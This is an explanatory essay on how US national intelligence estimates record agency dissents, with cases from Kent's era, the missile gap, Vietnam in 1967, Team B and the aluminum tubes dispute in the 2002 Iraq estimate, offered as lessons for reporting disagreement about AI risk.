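# Dissents and alternative views in US intelligence estimates, and what they suggest for reporting disagreement about AI risk

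## What is a national intelligence estimate, and what is a dissent in one?

A national intelligence estimate (NIE) is the US intelligence agencies' most formal joint written judgment on a national security question, such as how soon Iran could build a nuclear weapon. The eighteen agencies that make up the intelligence community include the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA), the State Department's small Bureau of Intelligence and Research (INR) and the Energy Department's intelligence office. An estimate states one main judgment on behalf of them all. An agency that rejects the judgment, or holds it with more or less confidence than the rest, can record its disagreement, called a dissent, in the estimate itself.

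The practice is relevant to AI risk because officials in that field also hear from experts who disagree. A single number or an agreed summary leaves out the reasons for the disagreement.

The Congressional Research Service's *Intelligence Estimates* (2011) describes estimates as judgments about the likely course of events in other countries. They do not compare US forces with foreign ones, and they usually leave out the details of what the US government plans to do. Sherman Kent, the historian who ran the CIA's estimates office from 1952 to 1967, wrote in the CIA essay *Words of Estimative Probability* that readers should be able to tell certain knowledge from reasoned judgment and see how sure the agencies are of each key statement.

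The National Intelligence Council (NIC) drafts and coordinates the estimates. It is part of the office of the Director of National Intelligence, who heads the intelligence community. Under the section of the U.S. Code titled *National Intelligence Council*, the council's members are senior analysts and outside experts whom the director appoints and can dismiss at will. Most are national intelligence officers, each responsible for a region or a subject. The Congressional Research Service's *The National Intelligence Council (NIC)* (2011) listed cyber issues and science and technology among the subjects. The council also issues intelligence community assessments, which are joint products that can also record disagreement but are usually less formal than an NIE.

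Finished estimates go to the president, senior officials and the two intelligence committees of Congress, but policymakers do not always rely on them. In 2004 Richard Kerr and three other senior intelligence officials reviewed the agencies' work on Iraq for the director. They concluded, as quoted by the Congressional Research Service, that with few exceptions NIEs "have not carried great weight in policy deliberations".

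### From request to release

The 2007 estimate on Iran's nuclear program is a good case for tracing the process, because Treverton's *CIA Support to Policymakers* (2013) reconstructs its history from interviews and documents.

An estimate begins with a request from senior civilian or military officials, from Congress or from the council itself. The Iran estimate had two such requests. The council decided in late 2006 that its assessment of Iran needed updating, and members of Congress, who feared that the administration was preparing for war, put a demand for an Iran estimate into a defense law.

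A national intelligence officer then writes the terms of reference, which set the questions, the drafting duties and the schedule, and circulates them to the agencies for comment. The choice of questions matters because an agency can dissent from an answer but has no such remedy when a question is left out. Treverton faults the Iran estimate for defining its issue too narrowly. Policymakers wanted to know how worried to be about all of Iran's nuclear activity, but the estimate's lead judgment covered only secret weapons work.

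One or more analysts, often on loan from the CIA, write the draft, and the council critiques it before other agencies see it. Kerr's group noted that the drafters usually wrote the earlier papers that the estimate draws on, so an estimate rarely contains new analysis.

The next step is coordination, in which each agency reviews the draft separately and then representatives of all the agencies meet to go through it line by line. They agree on wording, amend it or signal a dissent, and they assign a level of confidence to each key judgment. These meetings can get heated. The Iran estimate took several rounds of coordination, each lasting several days.

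John McLaughlin, who oversaw estimates as deputy director of central intelligence, told the staff of the 9/11 Commission that negotiation among agencies waters judgments down. Other officials told the same staff that coordination brings disagreements to the surface and clarifies them. Both can happen in the same meeting. The right to dissent makes the better result possible, because an agency that can print its own position has less need to bargain for wording vague enough for every agency to accept.

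The agency heads give final approval as the National Intelligence Board, which the director chairs. The Iran draft had almost reached this stage in June 2007 when new intelligence arrived, and the team reassessed everything. The revised estimate found that Iran had halted its nuclear weapons program in 2003. When the board met on November 27, it judged this finding so important that it belonged in the first sentence.

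The president received a briefing the next day. The full estimate ran to 140 pages with 1,500 source notes, and it opened with its key judgments, a short section that is often all a senior reader sees. Estimates are normally secret, and the board had explicitly decided to keep this one secret too. President Bush declassified the key judgments anyway, partly because he expected a leak, and the public read them on December 3. The opening clause about the halt overshadowed the rest, including a footnote defining "nuclear weapons program" to exclude Iran's declared civil enrichment of uranium. The footnote was a definition rather than a dissent, but it shows how easily a hurried reader can miss text at the bottom of a page.

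The time it takes to produce an estimate varies a great deal. The Council on Foreign Relations' *National Intelligence Estimates*, a background page from about 2008, reports that the Iran estimate took seventeen months and the 2002 estimate on Iraq's weapons took less than three weeks.

### Whose estimate it is

By law, an estimate states the official position of the Director of National Intelligence, and the council that writes it works for the director. Until 2005 the Director of Central Intelligence, who also ran the CIA, had the same authority. Agency heads can argue with the director but cannot outvote the director, even if most of them disagree. An agency that remains unpersuaded does not have to concur and can dissent. That right goes back to the first directives of 1946, and the U.S. Code now requires the council to include "alternative views held by elements of the intelligence community".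 An older wording, which the Congressional Research Service quotes, called for such views only "whenever the Council considers appropriate".

An estimate states the director's judgment even if most agencies disagree with it. If twelve of the eighteen dissented, the judgment would stay the same and the twelve dissents would be attached. If only one agency dissents, the other seventeen have not necessarily examined its argument and found it wrong. Some may have little expertise in the subject. The Council on Foreign Relations lists Coast Guard Intelligence and the Drug Enforcement Administration as possible participants, alongside the Energy Department, whose laboratories design nuclear weapons. On a question about centrifuges, agreement from the Coast Guard and the DEA adds very little support to the director's judgment.

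Practice has been messier than the law implies. The Belfer Center's *National Intelligence Estimates* lists as an improvement that the Iran estimate printed differing assessments "instead of 'voting'" on the key judgments to reach a consensus, which suggests that votes had been taken on earlier estimates. The director's official position also doesn't always match the director's own opinion. Robert Gates, who was William Casey's deputy in the 1980s, wrote that Casey more than once approved an estimate he disagreed with and gave policymakers his personal view separately.

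The director also needs the agencies to take part. The Straits Times' *'Little lily pads'*, a Reuters story from shortly before the November 2026 midterm elections, reported that the CIA had stopped co-authoring assessments with the council in 2025 and that the council's output had slowed. The CIA replied that it "participates fully", and an official in the director's office said output was close to its historical trend. Another version of the Reuters story, excerpted in Drudge Retort's *US Intelligence Sharing Has Fractured Under Trump*, adds that, according to one official, the CIA has recently begun co-authoring some assessments again. If agencies write alone, their disagreements end up in separate papers, and "everybody can pick their own lily pad to listen to", as the former intelligence official Morgan Muir told Reuters.

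### The forms a dissent takes

Agencies traditionally dissent in a footnote. A number marks the disputed sentence, and the note at the bottom of the page gives the agency's name and position. Officials still say that an agency "takes a footnote" when it dissents, wherever the dissent appears. An alternative view puts the dissent in the main text or a box and includes the reasons for it.

Parallel text puts both positions in the same passage. The Iran estimate judged that Iran probably would be able to produce enough highly enriched uranium for a weapon between 2010 and 2015. A short parenthesis directly after this reported INR's view that Iran was unlikely to get there before 2013, "because of foreseeable technical and programmatic problems", so a reader learns who disagrees, by how much and roughly why. The same key judgments record that the Energy Department and the National Intelligence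 Council had only moderate confidence that Iran had halted its *entire* weapons program. The council drafts the director's estimates, yet it was on record with less confidence than this one expressed.

Readers who see a phrase such as "most agencies judge" can tell that some agency disagrees, but not which one or why. The presidential commission that examined the Iraq estimate objected to such vague language because it "may obscure situations in which the dissenting agency has more expertise than the majority", as quoted by the Council on Foreign Relations.

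Readers also mistake analyses of alternatives for dissents. A dissent is a position that an agency holds and will defend. In an analysis of alternatives, the analysts drafting an estimate assess other plausible explanations or outcomes. Intelligence Community Directive 203 (ICD 203), the standing rule on analytic standards, requires this even when every agency concurs. The Iran estimate had an annex of alternative hypotheses about what the new intelligence might mean, and nobody had to believe any of them.

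In competitive analysis, two or more teams receive the same question and evidence and report separately. Any disagreement becomes visible only when someone compares the reports. The Iran estimate also came close to this. According to the Belfer Center, an outside group tested an alternative theory of the new intelligence. In a full competitive exercise, the group would have answered the whole question in its own report.

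A reader who mistakes a hypothesis in an annex for a dissent will think the agencies disagree more than they do. Inferring from the absence of a dissent that no other explanation is plausible makes the matter seem more settled than it is.

### Likelihood and confidence

Some dissents are about likelihood, which is how probable the agencies judge an event or state of affairs to be. Others are about confidence, which is how sound the agencies consider the evidence and reasoning behind that judgment, not a probability.

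The Iran estimate, whose key judgments Treverton reprints, defined its terms in a box. "Probably" and "likely" mean a better than even chance, and "unlikely" and "remote" mean a worse than even chance. "Might" and "may" mean the agencies cannot assess the likelihood, and "we cannot rule out" refers to an improbable event with consequences serious enough to mention. High confidence generally rests on high-quality information, or on a question that allows a solid answer. Moderate confidence means the information is credible and plausible but not good enough, or not corroborated enough, for high confidence. Low confidence means the information is questionable or fragmentary, or the agencies have serious doubts about the sources.

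Two agencies are assessing whether Norland, an invented country, will test a long-range missile within a year. Both say "probably", and when pressed both put the chance at 70 percent. Agency A has high confidence because it has satellite pictures of a launch site in preparation, intercepted orders that fit the pictures, and an engineer's account that it has checked against both. Agency B suspects that Norland planted the orders and that the engineer is passing on rumor, so it has low confidence. It bases its 70 percent on little more than the fact that Norland has tested in seven of the past ten years.

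The average of the two agencies' figures is still 70 percent, which hides their disagreement. But the agencies give a president different reasons to act or wait. If B is right about the evidence, another month of intelligence collection could move the estimate to 30 percent or to 90, so waiting may be quite useful. If A is right, another month will probably change the estimate little.

Real estimates don't separate likelihood and confidence so neatly. A National Intelligence University paper, written in 2019 and released in 2024, calls them "separate but not separable", since the same factors matter for both. It gives the invented example of a judgment, held with low confidence, that Sylvania will "almost certainly" invade Freedonia tomorrow. The paper rightly calls this nonsensical, because evidence too weak to trust cannot support near certainty. Agencies have also disagreed about what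 confidence measures. All of them put the quality of the sources first, but some added the number of assumptions, the difficulty of the question or the chance of deception. "Low confidence" may therefore mean thin sources at one agency and a hard question at another. In the Norland case, the president could not learn from the label alone that Agency B thinks the intercepted orders are fake.

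## How were dissents recorded and used before 2002?

US intelligence agencies had a right to dissent before the national intelligence estimate (NIE) existed. A directive of February 8, 1946 required the small intelligence group that preceded the CIA to "note any substantial dissent by a participating intelligence agency" in its reports. The National Security Council (1947) restated the rule in its first intelligence directive, dated December 12. National intelligence had to carry "an agreed statement of substantial dissent" unless the agencies officially concurred in it. General Walter Bedell Smith introduced the NIE in late 1950, soon after he became Director of Central Intelligence.

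"Agreed" was an awkward word because it gave those who prevailed in an argument a say in how dissenters described it. The National Security Council soon dropped it. *Foreign Relations of the United States, 1945–1950, Emergence of the Intelligence Establishment* notes that the council changed the sentence in July 1949, and the revised text asks only for "a statement of substantially differing opinions".

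A September 1948 directive set out grounds for dissent. Sherman Kent, the long-serving head of the CIA's estimates office, reprints parts of it in his history of the practice. An agency could concur, concur with a comment, or dissent. It was to consider whether the draft got facts wrong, drew invalid conclusions, left out something relevant, or misled through its emphasis. The directive's stated purpose was to tell readers each department's views on disputed points within its own field. A broader directive in 1953 let any agency dissent from any feature of an estimate if it identified itself and stated its position.

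### Kent on when to dissent

*The Law and Custom of the National Intelligence Estimate* (Kent, 1976) describes how these rules worked between 1950 and 1967. Kent thought the agencies needed to be able to dissent because the director had authority over the text. In his view, the estimates would have become "meaningless platitudes" if the agencies had negotiated wording that everyone could accept, and the agencies would have rebelled if the director had forced his judgments on them.

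Kent had seen how easily agreed wording could hide a disagreement. In March 1951 his colleagues on the Board of National Estimates, the senior panel that oversaw drafting, approved a sentence calling an attack on Yugoslavia "a serious possibility". When he then asked what odds they had in mind, one member said 80 to 20 in favor of an attack, another said 20 to 80, and the rest fell in between. Nobody had dissented, because the phrase was vague enough to fit all of their estimates.

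The chairman of a coordination meeting had to keep trivial disputes away from the agency heads while forcing serious ones into the open. Kent writes that the chairman considered how important the point was, how stubbornly the agency's representative held to it, whether he would take it to his boss, and whether the boss would turn it into a formal footnote. The chairman would happily settle a minor matter by changing a few words. If the point affected the meaning of the paper, he was not supposed to give way, and he would urge the representative to write a dissent so that the meeting could move on.

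A dissenting footnote was "the very last place" a representative wished to end up, so he would first try one amendment after another. Kent admits that by the time the chairman had isolated a real dispute, some of the draft's sharper sentences had usually been softened to satisfy other possible dissenters. Hurried estimates made this worse, because nobody had time to work out which views actually clashed or to make the dissenters state theirs clearly.

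Kent recalled that the agencies disagreed about what the evidence was worth and what it supported, never because one side had evidence that the other lacked. On some questions neither side had much more than a hunch. On others, he suspected that an agency was dissenting to protect its own interests. When the Air Force wanted money to develop a nuclear-powered aircraft, it dissented from any suggestion that the Soviets were unenthusiastic about building one. The Navy, which was blockading the coast of South Vietnam, dissented from any hint that supplies were getting through by sea. INR sometimes defended whatever policy the State Department was championing.

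Kent was the other party to most of these disputes. He reminds his readers that the dissenters "were dissenting from us" and not from some universal truth, and he adds that Army officers who defended Army doctrine sincerely equated it with the nation's safety. Scoblic, in *Beacon and Warning*, calls the predictive record of Kent's office "decidedly mixed". Its worst error came in September 1962, when it estimated that the Soviets were unlikely to put offensive missiles in Cuba. According to the editor's introduction to Kent's *Sherman Kent and the Board of National Estimates* (1994), the United States found the missiles only because the director, John McCone, ignored his analysts and pressed for reconnaissance flights. McCone could not have recorded his doubts in a footnote, because the estimate was formally his and law and custom barred the director from dissenting.

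Custom also governed the text of a dissent. One director said that a dissenter could write anything, even the Lord's Prayer, and at almost any length. In 1962 Roger Hilsman, the head of INR, dissented from an entire estimate on Laos and took nearly a thousand words to explain why. But when an agency wanted to attach a footnote of several hundred words to the conclusions at the front of a paper, the chairman thought the note would get undue prominence. He made the agency print a short version there and refer readers to the full argument further back. The agency worried, surely rightly, that many readers would never reach the body of the text.

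Dissenters could not write "I told you so", or question the sanity or morals of the other side. Allen Dulles, director of central intelligence from 1953 to 1961, once warned a dissenter that he would answer an offensive footnote with a footnote of his own, and that the two could go on like that indefinitely. Until 1965, footnotes gave only the dissenting official's title. The estimates began printing dissenters' names in November of that year, after Robert McNamara, the secretary of defense, came across a military dissent and asked who this "nameless dissenter" was.

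Printing dissents also discouraged officials from taking their case to the president privately. During a briefing on Soviet forces, an Air Force general told President Eisenhower that he disagreed with one of the estimate's findings. Eisenhower asked whether the estimate had a footnote saying so. It didn't, so he had Dulles withdraw the paper and put the general's view through coordination. No other agency supported the view, and it went into a footnote.

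### The cost of taking a footnote

Kent wrote as the man whose text the agencies were attacking, while Robert Carlin spent years on the dissenting side as head of INR's Northeast Asia division from 1989 to 2002. Carlin's wry newspaper article, *Spooks and the Art of the Dissenting Footnote*, compares footnotes to "unpleasant noises at a banquet". By his account, colleagues treated them as a sign of bad breeding and INR as the worst-bred agency.

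In his account, analysts rarely minded dissenting, but their superiors often lost their nerve. An agency that shared INR's doubts could stay quiet and hope that INR would speak up. If this was common, a lone INR footnote may have reflected the doubts of several agencies, and the absence of footnotes did not prove that everyone agreed.

Carlin also explains why so many dissents were unhelpful. A good dissent gives the rival judgment and the reason for it, but agencies short of space often wrote only that the main judgment was wrong or that the evidence did not support it. A string of such notes looked like whining. He also hints that people got rid of dissents by changing the main text late in the process so that the footnote no longer seemed to respond to anything. The final meeting would then delete the footnote, leaving the dispute unresolved.

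His article is one insider's account, and INR benefited from its reputation. But Kent, who chaired the board that produced the estimates, describes the same reluctance.

### The missile gap

In the late 1950s many American politicians and journalists believed that the Soviet Union would soon have far more intercontinental missiles than the United States. The intelligence agencies disagreed about the numbers and recorded their disagreement in the estimates.

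In the August 1960 estimate, NIE 11-8-60, the director's preferred projection was about 150 Soviet missiles on launchers by mid-1961 and 400 by mid-1963. Air Force intelligence projected about 200 and 700, while the Army and Navy projected about 50 and 200. The highest figure for mid-1961 was four times the lowest, though that date was less than a year away. Readers could also see who had made each projection, which was useful because the Air Force was seeking money for its own missiles and bombers, and the other services were competing for the same budget.

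Photographs from the first reconnaissance satellites then led to a new estimate in September 1961, which cut the main figure to between 10 and 25 launchers. The Air Force again dissented in favor of a higher figure, saying the Soviets had already had about 50 in mid-1961. Historians now usually count four operational launch pads for the first Soviet intercontinental missile, plus one or two at its test range.

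The Air Force's estimate was the furthest off, but the Army and Navy were also too high by a factor of about ten. The true number lay well outside the range the agencies printed in 1960. They all relied on the same thin evidence and projected how many missiles the Soviets could build, with little idea of how many they had chosen to build. It would have been a mistake to treat the spread between the agencies as a margin of error, or to pick a number in the middle.

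Politicians exploited the high figures in the missile gap debate, but in 1960 the estimators had no low figures to offer. Kent's later claim that the debate "owed but little to the shortcomings of intelligence" is therefore too kind to the estimators. The dissents did at least show that the number was in serious doubt, which gave the president a reason to want better evidence before paying for a larger force.

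### Enemy strength in Vietnam, 1967

The agencies settled a dispute of this kind before printing the November 1967 estimate on Communist forces in South Vietnam (SNIE 14.3-67), when Kent was still running the estimates office.

The US military command in Saigon put the enemy's strength at just under 300,000. CIA analysts who had studied captured documents thought the total was closer to 500,000, and Sam Adams was the most insistent of them. Most of the gap came from disagreement over whether to count the part-time militia who defended villages and hamlets.

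Both sides had reasonable arguments. The command said that the militia were mostly old people, women and boys with few weapons, that they could not mount an offensive, and that nobody knew how many there were. The CIA analysts answered that the militia laid many of the mines and booby traps that killed American soldiers, and that they supplied recruits to the regular units. They also pointed out that the command could count militiamen killed by American troops as enemy losses. If the enemy total left the militia out, subtracting those deaths would make the enemy appear to shrink faster than it did.

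Politics was also an obstacle. In August 1967 General Creighton Abrams, the deputy commander, cabled Washington that a total of 420,000 or more would contrast sharply with the roughly 299,000 the command had given the press. He feared that reporters would draw a gloomy conclusion about the war.

In September Richard Helms, the director, sent his Vietnam adviser, George Carver, to Saigon to end the argument. The published estimate gave these figures:

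| Category | Estimated strength |
|---|---|
| Regular forces | 118,000 |
| Guerrillas | 70,000–90,000 |
| Administrative and support troops | 35,000–40,000 |
| Military total | 223,000–248,000 |
| Political cadres, listed separately | 75,000–85,000 |
| Village and hamlet militia | No current figure |

Adding the political cadres to the military total gives 298,000 at the lower end, almost exactly the number the command had given reporters. In return, the CIA got a passage of prose acknowledging that the militia existed, mentioning documents suggesting about 150,000 of them in early 1966, and stating that they had since suffered heavy losses.

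A careful reader could have worked out from this passage that the totals omitted a large group, but not that the CIA's own analysts believed the relevant number to be around half a million, or that the command had resisted any higher total partly because of how it would look in the newspapers. No agency recorded the rival count in a dissent. According to Kent, a chairman was not supposed to compromise on a point that affected the meaning of the paper, and it is hard to think of a point that affected this one more. The two sides kept the command's number and changed what it measured, instead of agreeing on a middle figure.

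At the end of January 1968, Communist forces attacked cities and towns across South Vietnam in the Tet offensive. Over the next few months, the CIA went back to its higher count. Tet did not prove Adams right, since regular and guerrilla units did most of the fighting and the value of the militia remained open to argument. But officials who learned of that argument only after the offensive had lost the chance to consider it beforehand. Readers of the 1960 missile estimate got numbers that were worse in some respects, but a far more honest account of how little the agencies agreed.

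### Team A and Team B

By the mid-1970s some conservatives thought the estimates understated the threat from Soviet strategic forces, and that footnotes could not fix this because all the agencies shared the same assumptions. The president's board of outside intelligence advisers proposed a competitive analysis that would set an independent team against the government's estimators. William Colby, then the director, turned the idea down in 1975. His successor, George H. W. Bush, accepted it in 1976.

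The government analysts writing that year's estimate of Soviet strategic forces became Team A. Team B was three panels of outsiders. Two studied technical subjects: the accuracy of Soviet missiles and the quality of Soviet defenses against low-flying aircraft. The third, the one most people mean by "Team B", examined Soviet strategic aims. Richard Pipes, a Harvard historian of Russia, chaired it, and its members included Paul Nitze, a veteran official who distrusted arms control with Moscow.

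Pipes's panel concluded that earlier estimates had misread Soviet motives because analysts assumed Soviet leaders thought about nuclear war much as Americans did. In the panel's view, the analysts had counted weapons carefully but paid too little attention to what Soviet leaders and military writers said the weapons were for. The panel judged that Moscow wanted superiority and the ability to fight and win a nuclear war, not merely to deter one.

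Outsiders are useful for challenging an assumption that every agency shares, since no agency will write a footnote against something it takes for granted. But Team B's reasoning was weaker. It found no evidence that the Soviets had deployed a way to detect submarines without sonar, yet suggested that they might have done so anyway. It expected perhaps 500 Backfire bombers by early 1984, and the Soviets had roughly half that many. In 1989 an internal CIA review found that the official estimates from 1974 to 1986 had overstated how fast the Soviets would modernize their strategic forces. Team B had therefore argued for a faster build-up when the official estimates of its pace were already too high.

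The Senate intelligence committee reviewed the episode in 1978. Its main complaint was that the panel on Soviet aims represented only one segment of expert opinion. Nobody had recruited a panel to argue that the estimates were too alarming. Pipes defended the panel for years afterwards, arguing that Bush had picked members with a different outlook to test the official view, and that a balanced panel would have produced another compromise. His answer is partly fair, because a one-sided panel can find weaknesses in an argument. But its conclusions don't show where informed opinion lies, and many people read them as if they did after the findings leaked to the press in late 1976.

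Team B's report also had its own questions and emphasis, so readers had to work out for themselves which of the teams' disagreements were about evidence and which came only from different assumptions about Soviet leaders.

Team B was one of many experiments in those years. In his 2026 history *Tackling Today's Intelligence Challenges*, Marchio, a senior evaluator of intelligence analysis, calls the scope of innovation between 1972 and 1976 unprecedented. He argues that many of the initiatives then disappeared and that the agencies had to rediscover them after the September 11 attacks and the Iraq war.

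### The Casey years

Some estimators had already begun to move away from giving a single best answer with objections underneath. Keith Clark, who spent twenty years in Kent's office, told Kent that Dulles had done lasting damage by insisting on a single answer. Clark recalled that in the mid-1960s drafters started to give a judgment and their reasons, and then to explore how it might prove wrong, which he thought was more useful than trying to predict the future.

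William Casey, director from 1981 to 1987, gave disagreement between agencies more room, and some dissents moved from the footnotes into the main text. This addressed two of the complaints above, that busy readers miss footnotes and that footnotes are too short for an argument.

Critics of the estimates in those years mostly accused Casey of pressing analysts to share his strong views on the Soviet Union and Latin America. John Horton, the national intelligence officer for Latin America, resigned in 1984 and said that Casey had wanted him to rewrite an estimate on Mexico to make the country look less stable. In 1991 Melvin Goodman, a former CIA analyst of Soviet affairs, told the Senate intelligence committee that Casey and his deputy Robert Gates had slanted intelligence to suit policy. Gates denied it, and the Senate confirmed him as director.

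Placing dissents more prominently helped agencies that disagreed with the director, but it did little for Horton, who worked for the director and had no agency through which to record a dissent in a footnote.

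## What did the State and Energy Departments dispute in the 2002 Iraq estimate?

In September 2002, while Congress was debating whether to authorize war with Iraq, four senators asked for a National Intelligence Estimate (NIE) on Iraq's weapons. The agencies had never written one devoted to the subject, and their last full joint assessment of it was nearly two years old. According to *The Rapid Production of the October 2002 National Intelligence Estimate*, a chapter of the Senate Intelligence Committee's 2004 report on prewar intelligence, the national intelligence officer in charge finished the estimate in three weeks.

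The agencies met for two days to coordinate a draft covering Iraq's nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, its missiles and drones, its military doctrine and its links to terrorism. One Energy Department analyst said afterwards that "lots of good scientific debate did not occur". Another was satisfied because the text included Energy's position on Iraq's aluminum tubes. The committee concluded that more time might have fixed minor inaccuracies but not the fundamental flaws. That is surely right about the tubes, since the CIA and Energy had been arguing about them for more than a year without either persuading the other.

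The estimate's declassified key judgments, *Iraq's Continuing Programs for Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2002), begin by stating that Baghdad had chemical and biological weapons and, if left unchecked, would probably have a nuclear weapon within the decade. Most agencies judged that Iraq was reconstituting its nuclear program, meaning it was restoring its ability to enrich uranium for a weapon. They thought Iraq was unlikely to have a nuclear weapon before 2007 unless it obtained weapons-grade material from abroad. The agencies held this nuclear judgment with moderate confidence, according to *Case Study*, the Iraq chapter in the 2005 report of the presidential commission that investigated the estimate.

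### Reconstitution and the aluminum tubes

After the 1991 Gulf War, US analysts learned that Iraq had been much closer to a nuclear weapon than any of them had thought. For the next ten years they suspected that Iraq wanted to restart its nuclear weapons program, but they found no firm evidence that it had. As late as December 2000 they reported that Iraq did not seem to have taken any major steps toward doing so.

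In March 2001, intelligence reports indicated that Iraq was trying to buy tubes made of a high-strength aluminum alloy called 7075-T6. The United States obtained samples from a shipment seized on its way to Iraq. The CIA concluded that the tubes were for gas centrifuges, which enrich uranium, and that Iraq had therefore restarted its nuclear program. The Energy Department thought the tubes were more likely to be casings for small artillery rockets.

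The estimate had to address whether Iraq was reconstituting its nuclear program and whether the tubes were for centrifuges. If the tubes were for centrifuges, Iraq was almost certainly restarting the program, because it had no other use for centrifuge parts. But if they were for rockets, Iraq might still have been restarting the program by other means. The Energy Department was therefore not contradicting itself when it rejected the CIA's view of the tubes but accepted its conclusion about the program.

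| Agency | Was Iraq reconstituting its nuclear program? | Were the tubes for centrifuges? |
|---|---|---|
| CIA and Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) | Yes | Yes, most likely |
| National Security Agency (NSA) and the imagery agency | Yes | Yes, most likely |
| Energy Department | Yes, because of other evidence | Probably not |
| State Department's intelligence bureau (INR) | The evidence did not make the case | Probably not |

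The CIA and DIA did the analysis behind the majority view of the tubes. The NSA, which intercepts communications, and the agency that studies satellite imagery agreed with them at the coordination meeting, though neither specializes in rockets or centrifuges. Only INR dissented on reconstitution.

### Were the tubes suitable for rockets?

The commission considered this the agencies' worst failure on the tubes, because they could have looked up the answer. Iraq already had a ground-launched 81-millimeter rocket, the Nasser 81. In 1996 it had told the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear inspectors, that it made the rocket from 7075-T6 aluminum. The tubes Iraq was now trying to buy had exactly the same dimensions as the ones in that rocket, including wall thickness. Defense Department engineers told the commission that fourteen countries, including Russia and Switzerland,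 had used the same alloy in rockets.

The US Army's National Ground Intelligence Center, the government's experts on conventional weapons, nevertheless assessed in September 2002 that the tubes were "highly unlikely" to be rocket casings. The center thought the walls were too thick and the manufacturing tolerances (the permitted deviations from specified measurements) too strict. Its two main rocket analysts later said they had not known the dimensions of Iraq's Nasser 81 rocket. The Energy Department had published them in August 2001, but the analysts said they never received the report and had no access to the IAEA's information. They had called the tolerances excessive without knowing what tolerances the Nasser 81 or comparable American rockets required. The center later conceded to the Senate committee that lightweight rockets of this kind typically use 7075-T6 aluminum.

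The Army's error also misled the CIA's analysts, who became more confident that the tubes were for centrifuges once the rocket specialists had all but ruled out rockets. When a CIA paper mentioned that some agencies favored a conventional explanation, it added that the national experts on conventional weapons found this highly unlikely. To an official reading that paper, Energy would have seemed like a nuclear agency commenting on a subject that the Army knew better.

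The CIA also rejected a simple check on its judgment that the tubes were for centrifuges. Iraq had probably copied the Nasser 81 from an Italian air-to-ground rocket, the Medusa, and a CIA officer suggested getting the Medusa's exact specifications and comparing them with the tubes. In early September 2002 the agency decided this was unnecessary because it had already reached its judgment. Neither the CIA nor the DIA obtained the specifications until well after the invasion began.

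Iraq said the tubes were for rockets. The CIA and the Army center called this a cover story, and the Army analysts reasoned that Iraq was telling it because it knew its real plans had been discovered. The suspicion was reasonable, since Iraq had deceived inspectors before. But under this reasoning, evidence for rockets counted as further evidence of a hidden centrifuge program, and the commission complained that nothing could have disproved the theory.

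### Could the tubes have worked in a centrifuge?

The centrifuge question was harder, and the commission judged the CIA's position on it more defensible. A gas centrifuge holds uranium gas in a tall, thin tube, called a rotor, and spins the tube at very high speed. The heavier form of uranium moves toward the wall, and the lighter form, which a weapon needs, becomes slightly more concentrated near the middle. Each machine separates only a little, so the gas has to pass through many of them in turn.

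Every agency agreed that the tubes *could* serve as rotors. The CIA stressed this agreement when it briefed senior officials, and many analysts at the CIA and DIA took it as a sign that Iraq was restarting its program. But Energy thought Iraq would have been foolish to choose these tubes, because they were too narrow and their walls were too thick.

The tubes' diameter affects how much gas can flow through a centrifuge. At the CIA's request, Energy's Oak Ridge National Laboratory tested the tubes and found that they could enrich uranium, but poorly. Before the Gulf War, German engineers had helped Iraq build a prototype with carbon-fiber rotors, which could do four to five times as much separation as a machine with the aluminum tubes. Iraq would have needed 10,000 to 14,000 machines with the tubes to make enough uranium for one weapon a year. Dividing by four or five, it would have needed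 roughly 2,000 to 3,500 machines like the older prototype.

The majority did not dispute this arithmetic. All the agencies accepted the statement in the estimate's key judgments that about 25,000 centrifuges with tubes of this size could produce material for roughly two weapons a year, or one weapon a year for every 12,500 machines.

Iraq was trying to buy enough tubes for 100,000 to 150,000 centrifuges. In theory, these could have produced material for eight to ten weapons a year, but Energy pointed out that no country secretly seeking a bomb had ever run so many. An army that fires rockets in salvos could easily use that many tubes as casings.

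The CIA compared the tubes' wall thickness with that of two old designs, one by the American physicist Jesse Beams and the other by the Austrian engineer Gernot Zippe. It noted that Iraq had built or worked on aluminum rotors with walls more than 3 and even 6 millimeters thick. The CIA's best argument was that Iraq would build what it could rather than what was ideal, and these old designs were the only ones it had managed without extensive foreign help.

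The Energy Department replied that Iraq already knew about a much better design from the Germans and would probably return to it. Beams had never got his machine to work beyond a pilot plant, so a resemblance to it proved little. The best version of Zippe's design needed walls no thicker than a figure that remains classified. Paul Kerr reported in *Iraq Intelligence Failures* (*Arms Control Today*, 2004) that the Senate committee also found the CIA had been wrong to say that the tubes' dimensions matched a published design from the 1950s.

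The CIA also hired contractors to test whether the tubes would survive being spun. In the first test, a tube reached 60,000 revolutions per minute. The estimate reported this result as only a rough indication and said that faster tests would follow. The caution was justified because the stress in a spinning tube rises with the square of its speed, so it is 2.25 times as high at 90,000 revolutions per minute as at 60,000.

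The faster tests took place in January 2003 and initially suggested that the tubes were too weak. The CIA objected that the contractors had not distinguished between failures of the tubes and failures of the test equipment. The contractors then issued corrected data, which the CIA took to show that the tubes could withstand 90,000 revolutions per minute. Energy disputed this conclusion. A former senior official told the commission that the tests were "like throwing a lighted match into gasoline". Even a clear pass would not have shown that the tubes were meant for centrifuges, because a tube strong enough for a centrifuge can still be meant for a rocket.

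Two further arguments concerned the way Iraq was buying the tubes:

- **Tolerances:** The CIA and DIA thought that only a nuclear program would justify the cost of such precise manufacturing. Energy agreed that the specifications seemed excessive for rockets, but said that they were looser than those Iraq had previously used for centrifuges. Iraq would also have had to modify the tubes substantially to make rotors out of them, so it made little sense to pay for precision first. Inexperienced engineers who copy a foreign product often demand more precision than they need.
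- **Price:** The estimate reported that Iraq was paying up to $17.50 per tube and treated this high price as a sign of the purchase's importance. Energy asked an American manufacturer for a quote and got a price of $19.27, without the tight tolerances. Iraq's price was therefore unremarkable.

In January 2003 the CIA sent senior officials a checklist of eight categories. The Senate Intelligence Committee's *Postwar Findings About Iraq's WMD Programs and Links to Terrorism* (2006) records that the checklist showed the tubes as suitable for a centrifuge in all eight and for a rocket in only two. But the tubes had the same alloy and dimensions as a rocket that Iraq had declared seven years earlier.

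Foreign governments were more careful. The British Joint Intelligence Committee, which prepares assessments for ministers, agreed that modified tubes could work in a centrifuge but noted there was no definitive intelligence linking them to a nuclear program.

### INR's dissent

INR explained its disagreement in two paragraphs at the end of the key judgments. It accepted that Saddam Hussein still wanted nuclear weapons and that Iraq was pursuing "at least a limited effort" to maintain and acquire related capabilities. But it did not think the activities that the agencies had detected made "a compelling case" that Iraq had an integrated and comprehensive program to acquire a weapon. INR said Iraq might have such a program, but the available evidence was inadequate to support that judgment.

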